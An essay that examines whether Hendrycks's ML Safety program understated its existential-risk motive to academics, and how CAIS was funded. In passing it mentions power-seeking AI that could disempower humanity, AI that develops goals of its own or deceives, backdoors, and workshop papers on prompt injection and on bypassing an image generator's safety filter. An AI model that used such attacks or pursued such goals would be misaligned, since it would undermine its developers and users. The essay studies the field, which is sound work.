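The paper and the newsletter differ most on value clarification, which means using AI to help people work out what they ought to want. The paper's examples were questions about sharing vaccines fairly and about people who spend most of their time talking to chatbots. In the newsletter, Hendrycks wrote that humanity might "lock in or destroy what is of value", and that some present practice might be a moral catastrophe nobody would want to repeat across the universe. A person can fear extinction without being a longtermist, but worrying about spreading moral mistakes to other planets is some evidence of longtermism. In the paper, the only trace of the moral catastrophe idea was a citation of "The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe", an article by the philosopher Evan Williams.

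Elsewhere, too, the authors were less guarded in their citations than in their text. They cited Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" when warning that malicious users might turn to AI for help in developing new weapons. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and asks what would happen if someone drew a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Hendrycks later gave newsletter readers a list of dangers he would have liked to discuss, and "Black Balls" came first. The authors also cited a 2020 research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety". They described it as an extensive commentary on safety research that considers cases with several stakeholders, which is accurate but doesn't reveal that the agenda is about human survival.

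Hendrycks and his co-authors also swapped one argument for another in making the case for work on "inner optimization", AI safety researchers' term for the danger that training will produce a system with a goal of its own, different from the one its developers intended. In the newsletter, Hendrycks said they had drawn on systems theory to motivate this problem because they expected others to find it more convincing. The paper accordingly relies on a maxim from John Gall's 1977 book about why systems fail, that "intrasystem goals come first", as when a department defends its budget at the expense of the organization. This is a good argument for studying the problem, but Hendrycks's comment shows that he chose it at least partly for its effect on readers, and a critic may fairly wonder how many of the paper's other arguments he chose for the same reason.

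Many academics probably first encountered the program through an even milder text, a summary Hendrycks wrote for the blog of Berkeley's AI laboratory. The site AIhub republished it on October 26, 2021. The summary mentions neither extinction nor catastrophe, and it illustrates rare events with pictures of birds on a road, a foggy street and a group of people in costume. It also leaves out external safety, the area in which the paper discussed nuclear crises. Hendrycks said he was previewing only some of the paper's directions, so the omission isn't sinister. Still, he wrote the summary within weeks of the newsletter comment, and someone who read only the summary would have associated the program with everyday concerns such as traffic and door locks.

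In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author explained the paper again for effective altruists, in the fifth post of the series "Pragmatic AI Safety". They wrote that much of the academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". They then presented many of the paper's research areas, and a few new ones, as ways to reduce that risk.

One of the additions is "power-averseness", or training systems not to acquire more power than they need. Power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system has a reason to seek it, and people have a reason to build systems that do. Hendrycks and his co-author warned that misaligned power-seeking systems "could permanently disempower humanity". They gave the problem the highest score for importance and said only a handful of people were working on it. The 2021 paper doesn't include it among its twelve problems, and comes closest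 in a sentence saying that systems sometimes develop unintended goals such as self-preservation. The authors may have left it out because it would have been hard to explain to academics without discussing a takeover. Hendrycks may equally have come to think it important later, since his group was still developing its first methods in 2022.

The effective altruists also got more of the doubts, because each area in the post has a section of criticisms. Under power-averseness, Hendrycks and his co-author ask what army would want a system that avoids power unless other countries agreed to the same restriction. Under moral decision-making, they list the complaint that linking alignment with ethics will "intimidate technical researchers", who would prefer to talk about "task preferences". So other people in the field were also recommending words that wouldn't frighten engineers, but here Hendrycks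 and his co-author kept the moral vocabulary.

None of this proves that Hendrycks gave effective altruists his real reasons and academics a cover story. He wanted something from effective altruists too. In the newsletter he asked people who feared extinction to stop sneering at those who studied attacks on image classifiers, and the obvious way to win respect for such work was to connect it with extinction. Some of his connections are thin. To explain why proxy gaming (raising a score without achieving what it stands for) matters to human survival, he wrote only "Obvious". In the 2022 post he and his co-author said they didn't regard every motivation they listed as decisive. But he later founded an organization devoted to the danger of extinction, which makes it very hard to believe that he invented the fear to please a newsletter's subscribers. Most likely he believed both sets of reasons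 and cared more about the one he left out of the paper.

### What a careful academic reader could have found

Hendrycks and his co-authors refer to existential risk most directly with the phrase "permanent catastrophe", which appears near the end of the appendix, where they advise new researchers on what to study. They score each of the twelve problems from one to three dots on importance, neglectedness and tractability, the same test effective altruists use to choose causes. They introduce the test without mentioning effective altruism and instead give a reason familiar to doctoral students, that somebody else may publish first on a popular topic.

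For example, their row for anomaly detection, the detection of unusual inputs, has two dots for neglectedness, meaning that the leading conferences gave the problem, or its neighbors, some attention. It has three for tractability, meaning that a large research effort would be highly fruitful and there was obvious easy progress to make. It also has three for importance, which is scored by whether progress would reduce the risk of catastrophes, not by how many people a problem affects today. One dot means that progress "reduces risks of catastrophes", two that it directly reduces the risk of potential permanent catastrophes, and three that it does so for the "more plausible" ones. Anomaly detection got three dots for importance because the authors thought it would help prevent a disaster from which humanity might never recover. No problem has a higher total, and only machine learning for cybersecurity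 equals it.

Adversarial robustness, or resistance to deliberate attacks, has the lowest total. It gets two dots for importance and tractability but only one for neglectedness, because it was already among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Adversarial robustness was Carlini's specialty, so the scale did not favor the field of at least one of the paper's authors.

Each of the twelve problems has at least two dots for importance. From the scale and the table, a reader could work out that Hendrycks and his co-authors thought progress on every problem would directly reduce the risk of a permanent catastrophe. Another of their tables, which sorts risks into three near-term kinds and one future kind, supports this. The future kind is the only one that progress on each of the twelve problems would reduce.

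This is the best evidence that the authors disclosed their concern, and some of the best evidence that the concern shaped their list. The examples in the main text can't account for the scores. The leading example of a rare event is a stop sign that a car misreads. Such a mistake can kill a family, and the same mistake across a whole fleet could be a catastrophe, but a country would recover from it, so it rates one dot on the authors' scale. They also describe the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes, but that wasn't permanent either. Yet robustness to rare events has two dots. The authors do say that later systems will work in settings more complicated than a road, which hints at something worse. Readers had to go to the newsletter to learn what that might be, because there Hendrycks wrote about powerful systems going off the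 rails.

A problem from AI ethics scores even lower. A team trying to stop a hiring program from ranking women below equally qualified men could claim three dots for tractability, because an auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results. It might get one or two for neglectedness, since fairness research already had its own conference. It would get none for importance. The program could deny thousands of women jobs they deserved, which is a serious injustice, but the paper uses "catastrophe" for fatal airliner crashes and for the nuclear disaster that the world narrowly avoided in the Cold War. The team could argue that widespread discrimination weakens a society until it can't cope with a real disaster, as AlgorithmWatch argues about human rights violations. That might earn one dot, but mainly for the danger to society rather than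 the injustice to the women.

The authors can answer that they had already put fairness outside the paper's scope, and that a scale for comparing cancer drugs needn't cover broken legs. That is fair for a ranking of twelve chosen problems. The answer is weaker given Hendrycks's hope that a third of the machine-learning field will work on safety, because the scale would then influence what thousands of people think is worth studying. The authors warned that their scores were a rough sketch, and that the neglected problems would soon become crowded if everybody followed them.

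They were also fairly open about wanting to change the field. The appendix, which takes its categories of risk from a US Defense Department framework, ends with a four-part strategy written partly in military language. They wanted to train "a force of ready personnel" who could build safety into advanced systems and operate them. They also wanted a research community, a set of agreed protocols, and alliances between universities, companies and governments. Academics who reached this page could see these ambitions, but the page explains little about their purpose.

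Later revision changed labels more than substance. Besides renaming external safety, it changed the definition of alignment. In 2021, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" described alignment as steering machine-learning systems. The final version, of June 2022, defined it as reducing hazards inherent in the model, as does the post for effective altruists. The new terms are closer to the language of safety engineers, but they neither hide nor reveal any fear of extinction. Hendrycks mentioned both the table of scores and the phrase "permanent catastrophe" in the newsletter in October 2021, so the table was not a late addition made after critics had started asking questions.

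### Into the open

Hendrycks gave up the implicit approach in the spring of 2022. In April he and several colleagues announced the AI Safety Arguments Competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes for short, persuasive arguments that the dangers of AI are real and important. They wanted arguments for policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers, and planned to test the best ones on each audience. They thought the researchers might already have heard about existential risk but felt no need to act on it.

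Six months earlier, Hendrycks had preferred to recruit machine-learning researchers with interesting problems rather than arguments, but now he was paying for arguments. He may have decided that interesting problems were not enough, or he may have wanted the arguments mainly for officials and executives, who don't do research. Either way, he would not have run a public contest to persuade people of a danger if he were trying to hide his belief in it. The contest does support the critics' separate claim that he was an advocate as well as a researcher. It also shows the same attention to what each audience would accept.

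In June 2022, the month of the ML Safety paper's final version, Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika published "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research". They wrote it for AI researchers, the audience for whom Hendrycks had earlier left existential risk implicit, and put the subject in the title. They discussed the use of AI in weapons, the permanent entrenchment of bad values, and systems that deceive people or seek power. They called these dangers speculative and offered a questionnaire that researchers could use to explain how their own projects might raise or lower the risk. So for readers who followed Hendrycks's work, the subject stayed implicit for about nine months and became explicit five months before Gebru's *Wired* article appeared.

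The program's NeurIPS workshop in December 2022 still kept to the four areas. Many machine-learning researchers probably learned how seriously the program's founder took the danger of extinction only when his center released its one-sentence statement in May 2023.

After that the center moved steadily into politics. In 2024 its political arm, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on mass casualties from AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. By 2026 the center was campaigning for an international slowdown. Critics who called ML Safety a form of existential-risk advocacy can say that events proved them right about its direction. The later campaigns are much weaker evidence about the paper, because campaigning openly in 2024 doesn't make it deceptive to have said little about extinction in 2021. They only make it more likely that Hendrycks had the same purpose in mind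 when he wrote the paper, which his newsletter comment had already shown.

### Concealment, tailoring or a notice few people read

The harshest reading is concealment, that the authors wanted academics to hold a false belief about why they had chosen these problems. The best support for this reading is Hendrycks's own account. He left out existential risk because he expected many academics to react badly to it, so he knew the information mattered to them. A grant applicant who stresses a project's practical uses, by contrast, usually thinks the committee would be indifferent to the rest.

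But someone hiding a motive doesn't usually publish it under his own name three weeks later, in a newsletter that anyone can read and that also came out as a podcast. The paper drew on advice from both sides of the supposed divide. The eighteen people thanked for comments include Beth Barnes, who later founded the evaluation group METR, and Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine-learning professor. The paper did refer to the danger in its appendix, in vague but true terms.

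Most defenders would call the wording ordinary tailoring. Suppose an engineer who fears earthquakes wants a landlord to bolt the bookcases to the walls, but the landlord thinks only cranks worry about earthquakes. The engineer mentions instead that toddlers climb on furniture, which is true and reason enough to install the same bolts. If Hendrycks and his co-authors had only recommended research on backdoors in this way, there would be little to complain about. But they also ranked research problems in their appendix, which is like telling the landlord which rooms to do first. A fear of earthquakes may give a different order from a concern for toddlers, so readers most needed to know the motive in the appendix, which is also where the paper came closest to stating it.

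Hendrycks's defense of the wording rests largely on the word "needless". He thought academics would throw out good research because of a term they associated with cranks. He had a point about the research, since a backdoor detector works or fails regardless of what its inventor fears. But the ranking was built on predictions of existential risk, which Cho thinks depend on one person's sense of what is likely. A researcher who agreed with him would have had a sound reason to reject the ranking, and a plain statement of the concern with extinction would have made it easier to do so.

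The record best fits deliberate understatement in the paper, combined with a frank public explanation where few of the paper's readers would look. In Field's 2025 survey, most respondents had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, a basic idea among the people to whom Hendrycks explained himself. If so many researchers were still unfamiliar with the idea in 2025, few can have been reading the Alignment Newsletter in 2021. The explanation let a journalist or a determined critic find out what the program was for, but it was much less help to a doctoral student choosing a topic.

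Better evidence could still change this judgment. Messages in which the authors discussed what to keep from reviewers would suggest concealment, as would an evasive reply from Hendrycks to someone who asked him about extinction at a conference that year. A straight answer would be evidence against it. To learn whether the wording misled anyone, a researcher could ask people who took up one of the twelve problems in the program's first two years what they thought the program was for, and whether knowing about its concern with extinction would have changed their choice. The understatement did little harm if most of them knew or didn't care, but it damaged the broad coalition it was supposed to build if many felt used when they read the extinction statement.

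All the testimony about motive comes from Hendrycks. In the newsletter he wrote that "we" kept existential risk implicit, which suggests that Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt at least accepted the wording. But the comment appeared as his own opinion, and he used the first person singular to describe what he would have liked to discuss about the connections with extinction. The others could have had their own reasons to sign, and Hendrycks hoped to recruit more researchers who had different reasons for working on the same problems. Carlini had spent years breaking the defenses that other researchers proposed, and could have wanted better ones because the existing ones failed. Schulman and Steinhardt had helped to write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, so their interest in AI accidents was older than the program, but this doesn't show that they had extinction in mind. Critics can hold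 Hendrycks to his own words, but they need separate evidence before they attribute his motives to the other three.

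## Who paid for the program, and did the money steer it?

Hendrycks kept extinction out of the argument of the 2021 paper, but at the end he and his colleagues acknowledge two fellowships that paid for his doctoral work. One came from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the other from Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder linked to effective altruism. Few academics in 2021 would have known what Open Philanthropy hoped to achieve by funding him.

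Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. AI is one of about a dozen causes it supports, along with vaccine trials and farm animal welfare. Its support for Hendrycks grew much larger after he founded CAIS in 2022.

### CAIS and its donors

Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to the center within a year, worth $12,485,288 in all.

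| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | A fellowship for philosophers, a workshop on robustness, and competition prizes |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | An "exit grant" |

Open Philanthropy knew it was funding work on existential risk. In its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, its staff describe the center as doing technical research and field-building to reduce "catastrophic and existential risks". In Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, they add advocacy to the description of the April grant, which was made a month before the center released its statement on extinction.

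Open Philanthropy expected the exit grant to keep CAIS running for about a year and gave no reason for ending its support. It still had money and remained interested in AI. In the same month, it gave $4,250,000 to 80,000 Hours, which steers people toward careers in AI safety.

Earlier funding came from FTX. The exchange's charitable arm, the Future Fund, opened in February 2022 and had made 262 grants and investments by the end of June, according to *Future Fund June 2022 update* (Beckstead, 2022). These totaled about $132 million, including about $20 million for AI. The fund gave more than a hundred outsiders budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to make grants. Staff screened their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. Several of these grants supported the ML Safety program or closely related work. One provided up to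 $490,000 for ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer course for up to 100 students. Another provided $50,000 in prizes for a contest in detecting backdoors.

Much more FTX money reached the center than these grants suggest. In October 2023, FTX's bankruptcy lawyers told a court that the company had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS during 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Cause IQ, a database built from American charities' tax filings, lists the center's total contributions for that year as $6,658,500. If both figures are right and the center booked all the FTX money as contributions, FTX supplied about 98% of what donors gave CAIS in its first year. Open Philanthropy approved its first grant in November 2022, but Good Ventures' tax filings list the payment under 2023. Gebru mentioned Bankman-Fried's fund only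 as the sponsor of one workshop, so she understated how much the program depended on him.

The lawyers wanted a subpoena for records of the payments and any contracts behind them. The motion doesn't establish whether CAIS still had the money or would return it. Some other recipients returned theirs or planned to. Pollard and Randles (2023), in *Stanford University will return ‘entirety’ of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million*, reported that the university was discussing repayment with FTX's lawyers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an alignment theory nonprofit, returned a $1.25 million grant, less its legal and administrative costs. ARC's staff call this a straightforward decision in *Funding from FTX*, because they hadn't spent most of the money and had other supporters. They thought it would be harder for organizations that had already spent theirs on projects they wouldn't otherwise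 have started. CAIS was probably in that position, since it had hardly any other donors in 2022.

The center has since found other donors, though it is uncertain how far it has moved away from effective altruist money. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, another summary of tax filings, lists $13.0 million in grants from other nonprofits in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $9.2 million of this, all of it in 2023. The 2024 grants come to about $2.3 million, including $360,869 from Georgetown University for a share of a larger research project and $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit for "research to ensure AI safety". The largest 2024 grant, just over $1 million, came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages accounts for wealthy donors and passes on money as they direct. The filings do not name the donor who chose the recipient. The list also omits two of Open Philanthropy's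 four grants, so it can't prove that Open Philanthropy's money had stopped.

### The workshop at NeurIPS

The program's money reached ordinary machine-learning researchers most directly through the ML Safety workshop of December 2022. The organizers advertised it to effective altruists as, to their knowledge, the first workshop at a leading machine-learning conference to emphasize and explicitly discuss existential risk. They offered $100,000 in prizes, and FTX's Future Fund was the sponsor.

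In *Wired*, Gebru cited the prizes as a sign of how the movement's donors set priorities. She wrote that the organizers were advertising $100,000 in "best paper awards", a sum she had not seen in any academic discipline. The total was right, but only $50,000 was for the best papers. The other $50,000 was for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI, which meant engaging with existing arguments for the danger or with strategies for reducing it.

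This correction helps both sides. Gebru's figure for the best-paper prizes was twice the real amount, which makes the workshop look more extravagant than it was. Such prizes are also common in academia, and the winning papers may have nothing to do with the sponsor's beliefs. But the half of the money she misdescribed supports her case better than her original claim did, because it paid researchers to connect their work to existential risk, the same fear that led the sponsor to give the money.

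An author who engaged with the arguments for extinction risk and found them weak might still have met the prize's written terms. But the program's own newsletter for machine-learning researchers described the prize more narrowly, as one for papers that discuss how they relate to reducing catastrophic or existential risks. A skeptic reading that would reasonably have concluded that the judges weren't looking for objections.

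The same newsletter item is good evidence against the accusation of concealment, at least by the autumn of 2022. Machine-learning researchers who looked up the prizes learned that the organizers cared about extinction, a concern the program had left implicit in 2021, and were offering $50,000 for writing about it.

Then FTX collapsed, and the Future Fund's staff resigned in November, weeks before the workshop. CAIS co-founder Oliver Zhang, posting as Oliver Z on the effective altruism movement's forum, confirmed that a competition had lost its funding because of the collapse, but his short reply doesn't identify it. He could have meant any of several contests, all larger than the workshop. That autumn the program's newsletter was promoting prizes of $625,000 for forecasting world events with machine learning and $100,000 for recognizing moral uncertainty, and it promised a $500,000 competition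 for new benchmarks.

The workshop went ahead, and Open Philanthropy paid part of the cost of the season's events. Its February 2023 grant included prizes for "safety-related competitions" at NeurIPS 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*. Those could be the prizes for the backdoor contest, for which FTX had promised $50,000, the workshop's paper prizes, or both. Either way, Open Philanthropy probably replaced FTX, another donor worried about extinction.

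*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) won one of the best-paper awards. It showed that a user with little skill could make GPT-3 abandon its developer's instructions, a serious weakness in products that companies were already selling. Another paper described how to get around the filter meant to block unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. A third reported that how well people recognize an image is related to how easily an attacker can fool a classifier with it. Gebru could have welcomed the work on Stable Diffusion, since she had also complained in her article about harmful output from image generators. The sponsor's fear of extinction evidently didn't keep papers about present problems out of the workshop or stop one from winning a best-paper award.

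### Hendrycks and effective altruism

Hendrycks's ties to effective altruism predate CAIS. He has reportedly credited 80,000 Hours with turning him toward AI safety as a career, while denying that he is an advocate of effective altruism. This connection matters more than any single grant because it concerns how he came to the subject. He then held Open Philanthropy's fellowship, explained the program to effective altruists in its early days, and ran the center first on Bankman-Fried's money and then on Moskovitz's. Judging by its funding, CAIS could fairly have been called an effective altruist organization in 2022.

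Hendrycks attacked the movement in a September 2026 essay, but a critic could reply that he did so only after it had stopped paying him. The exit grant came almost three years before the essay, and in 2022 CAIS depended on one donor for nearly all its income and could hardly have risked such an attack. So the essay is poor evidence that CAIS was independent of its donors while it needed them.

The changes of donor are better evidence of whether money steered the program. CAIS lost FTX as a donor in November 2022 and got notice from Open Philanthropy eleven months later, but its research priorities stayed much the same. In March 2024 it opened SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks with $250,000 in prizes. The competition was funded by Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, neither of whom is known as an effective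 altruist. The rules required entrants to separate safety clearly from general capability, as the center's researchers also demanded that year in "Safetywashing". Two years earlier, the program had announced a benchmark competition twice the size. If Bankman-Fried's or Moskovitz's money had kept Hendrycks on this course, he should have changed direction when it ran out. It seems much more likely that he had a plan and looked for people to fund it.

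Donors could have had a financial interest in AI safety as well as a belief in it. According to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations, mostly through its investment in Anthropic. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Investors in a company that markets itself as the careful one gain if the public comes to see safety as the main question about AI. The center did not end up serving that interest, since it now accuses Anthropic of using safety to win investors. But nobody could have known this in 2022, and it was reasonable then to suspect a financial motive.

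### People, topics and framing

Gebru wrote that research priorities "follow the funding". Money could influence researchers in three ways, and the evidence for them differs considerably. A donor can fund people who already share its views. It can fund certain topics, which attracts researchers who have no particular beliefs. Or it can reward researchers for using its terms to describe work they would have done anyway.

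The fellowship Hendrycks held is a clear case of a funder choosing people partly for their interests. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* records that the foundation picked five doctoral students from more than 397 applicants and promised them about $1.3 million over five years. The criteria included academic excellence and a wish to put AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts" at the center of their work. Open Philanthropy spent between $1 million and $2.4 million on each class from 2019 to 2022. NSF graduate fellowships do not require an interest in the long term.

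Selection of this kind doesn't have to change anybody's mind. A fellow who had worried about AI since she was twenty could truthfully say that the money never influenced her views. But selection helps people who hold a view stay in research, finish sooner and get noticed. After ten years, the view looks more common among successful scientists than it was among students.

But Open Philanthropy didn't insist on one set of views. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* covers a $2,325,000 award to a group that included Lydia Liu, who studied fairness in machine learning; Pratyusha Kalluri, who went on to write "The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" with Abeba Birhane; and Aidan Gomez, who told the Financial Times four years later that extinction fears were a distraction. People on both sides of the dispute over ML Safety received the same fellowship. The criterion of "long-term,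 large-scale impacts" was broad enough that someone worried about the power of technology companies could honestly meet it.

It is easy to find evidence that donors chose topics, but harder to interpret it. Open Philanthropy's *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research* describes a $265,000 grant for Cihang Xie, then early in his career, to study resistance to attacks "as a means to improve AI safety". The funder also gave $590,000 and $300,000 to two researchers at the University of Tübingen for work on robustness. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited applications from academics who had lost Future Fund grants, and awarded $350,000 to Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland to study how neural networks generalize.

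Robustness to attacks scored lowest in the 2021 paper partly because the topic was already crowded. Xie and the Tübingen researchers were specialists in it when they received their grants. The money probably let them do more of the same work, which is a weaker form of influence than persuading a translation specialist to study backdoors.

Funders with quite different worries also paid for the same research. In 2019 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began a program on defending machine learning against deception. By that year IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, was paying researchers to find backdoors in models, well before the 2021 paper listed them. IARPA was presumably worried about sabotaged software. For backdoors, critics can say at most that effective altruist money added to existing funding.

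The NSF's program is a stronger example of agenda-setting for critics to cite than the workshop. In 2023 the agency invited academics to apply to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program of about $20 million for building safety into systems that learn from data. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures shared the cost. The partnership was public, and the NSF's reviewers judged the applications. But a private donor with a firm view about extinction had helped create an official funding program on one of its favorite subjects. Most applicants would have seen a federal grant like any other, and a scientist who would have hesitated to take money from Open Philanthropy might have readily taken it from the NSF.

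Of the ways funders might have steered the work, paying for a particular framing has the most direct evidence but involved the least money. Besides the $50,000 at the workshop, the Future Fund put up $30,000 for three prizes at ECCV 2022, a major computer-vision conference. Judges were to choose the best papers on adversarial robustness, with a preference for those more relevant than usual to "long-term threat models". In principle, a group could have improved its chances by changing its paper's introduction and leaving the experiments the same.

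Critics have reason to worry about this even though the sums are small. Some researchers may have mentioned existential risk in papers about image classifiers because they wanted the prize, and readers may then overestimate how many specialists in image classifiers worry about it. The program's researchers later made a similar point about grant applicants who describe capability work as safety, and a cash award for explaining how one's work is relevant to extinction creates the same temptation.

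The defense is that a paid essay question is a harmless way to get researchers to consider a method's long-term purpose, which they may never have done. Other funders ask for similar statements. The NSF requires every applicant to explain a project's broader impacts, and a biologist seeking money for yeast research learns to mention its relevance to cancer. The workshop's organizers also made entry voluntary and offered as much money for papers that never mentioned the subject. These are fair points about the researchers who entered, but they don't remove the problem for a third party who later counts the papers.

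### Who pays for everyone else

Critics of the program rarely mention that the 2021 paper also had authors employed by companies that make money from machine learning. Carlini worked at Google and Schulman at OpenAI, and the paper lists its authors' employers under the title. Their salaries were probably worth far more than Hendrycks's fellowships. A company might like safety to be defined as a set of technical problems its own engineers can solve, leaving out wages and market power. AI ethics researchers raise this worry about the industry in general, and it has nothing to do with the far future.

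Corporate and foundation money have since mixed so much that it is hard to tell whose priorities a grant reflects. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in late 2023. Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder whom Gebru listed among effective altruism's billionaires, also helped. An academic with a grant from this fund has taken money from several of the companies under study, an effective altruist donor, and two foundations that have not taken a side in the dispute.

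AI ethics has donors too. In 2019 the NSF and Amazon agreed to contribute up to $10 million each to research on fairness in AI, while civil rights groups were criticizing Amazon for selling face recognition to the police. This arrangement closely resembled the safety program that Open Philanthropy joined four years later, except that Amazon was selling the products in question. Gebru's institute, DAIR, started in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. These donors also have political views and choose people who share their concerns.

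Hendrycks's defenders can fairly say that hardly any research on AI's effects would survive if taking money from a donor with opinions discredited it, but this doesn't clear the program, because a common practice can still distort a field. The AI ethics community has sometimes turned money down. Its main conference, FAccT, suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021 after Google forced out Gebru and then fired Mitchell. Dependence on a single donor matters too. Several foundations funded DAIR's launch, so the others could continue if one left, whereas CAIS had no other donor to turn to in 2022.

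### How to test for influence

Nearly all the evidence on whether the money steered the research consists of grants and the reasons donors gave for them. Showing that the money made a difference would require knowing what the researchers would have done without it.

The fellowship offers a way to test whether the money steered research. Open Philanthropy must have ranked its 397 applicants somehow, and the students who just missed a place in 2021 were probably very similar to those who just got one. An investigator could compare what the two groups published before they applied with what they published five years later. If the winners moved toward topics such as backdoors or deceptive AI and the near misses did not, the fellowship changed what people studied. If both groups kept to their earlier topics, it only supported the winners in work they were already doing. The 2021 class had only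 five fellows, so an investigator would need to pool it with the other classes, and the foundation would have to release its rankings.

FTX's bankruptcy is an even better test of whether the money steered research, because its timing had nothing to do with anyone's work. Some academics received their Future Fund money before November 2022, while others had been promised money and got nothing. If academics in the second group kept their topics, that would be evidence against steering. Because Open Philanthropy stepped in with rescue funding, an investigator would have to separate academics like Goldstein, who found a replacement, from those who never did.

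Reading what the same authors wrote next would be enough to judge whether the prizes steered their work. If a group explained its work's relation to existential risk in the autumn of 2022 and never mentioned the subject again once there was no award for it, that would suggest the prize had bought only some paragraphs. If the group kept writing about it or changed its experiments, the essay question would have done what the organizers hoped, and critics and supporters would disagree only about whether that was welcome.

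The center's free computing time may have had more effect than any prize. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* describes a cluster of 256 high-end processors that served more than 200 researchers in 2023. They worked on 63 projects, which produced 36 papers that were published or under review. In the center's survey, 70% of users said their projects would have been impossible at their current scope without the cluster. Gratitude to the center may have influenced their answers, and "at their current scope" could mean that they would have run a smaller experiment or none at all. The survey also doesn't show whether these people came to safety research because computing was free there. Comparing them with applicants the center turned away would help answer that. So would looking at their proposals to other providers. If an academic asked the center for time on a safety project and a university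 cluster for time on something else, that would be fairly precise evidence of how the free processors had affected their choice of topic.

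## Did existential risk crowd out other research?

Prizes and free computing time may have drawn some academics toward safety research, but that doesn't show that research on present harms lost anything because of it. Since 2024, researchers have described how the safety community recruits, mapped co-authorship, counted papers by subject, and tested whether headlines about extinction make people worry less about other dangers.

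### How the safety community recruits

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton examined how people working on AI safety formed a community and how they sustain it. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and trace its ideas to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They looked at four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, someone who enters a competition because of a forum post may turn the entry into a paper that the forum then discusses.

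Hendrycks's program fits this description, since it was active in at least three of the four areas: forums, papers and competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary undergraduate who studies computer science and is interested in the ethical consequences of technology. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forums, then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers in her spare time. If safety displaced ethics anywhere, it was probably among students like her, who had a general concern about technology and could as easily have ended up studying biased hiring software. Nobody knows how many there are. Researchers could survey members of campus safety groups about what they would have worked on otherwise, but it would be better to compare universities that got such a group early with those that got one late.

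The study wasn't designed to answer that question. Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left other communities, including AI ethics, out of their detailed analysis, so they can describe how one group gained influence but not what others lost. According to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Ahmed said at a workshop there that shared ideology had made the safety community's field-building "enviably effective". That could be true even if ethics researchers lost nothing, and it could also be a reason for them to adopt the same methods.

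The study's starting point also matters. Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that when the team set out in 2022 to learn who did safety work, they began with Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Anyone who traces a field outward from one donor's grants will tend to find people who share the donor's outlook, and is more likely to miss, for example, a professor who had spent ten years attacking image classifiers with government funding.

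Ahmed went further on the podcast than the study did. She described a community with its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organizations, which had also helped to create the National Science Foundation's $20 million safety program. She complained that technology companies had turned to language models "when they could have been working on all sorts of other things". But the companies had a simpler reason, because ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted to use a language model. The federal program is a better example of possible crowding out, because the government's share of the money could have paid for something else.

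### Two literatures that seldom meet

Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, measured how far apart the two communities are. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and FAccT. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. By keyword, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 mixed.

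Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same category. Roytburg and Miller also followed chains of co-authors up to five steps long. A safety researcher could reach an ethics researcher in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

They describe the links between the communities as fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. The comparison networks support this claim less well than they support the clustering. With shuffled labels, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains, so most of the concentration comes from a few prolific people who connect everyone in the field. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the figure to zero, but it also did so in the shuffled network.

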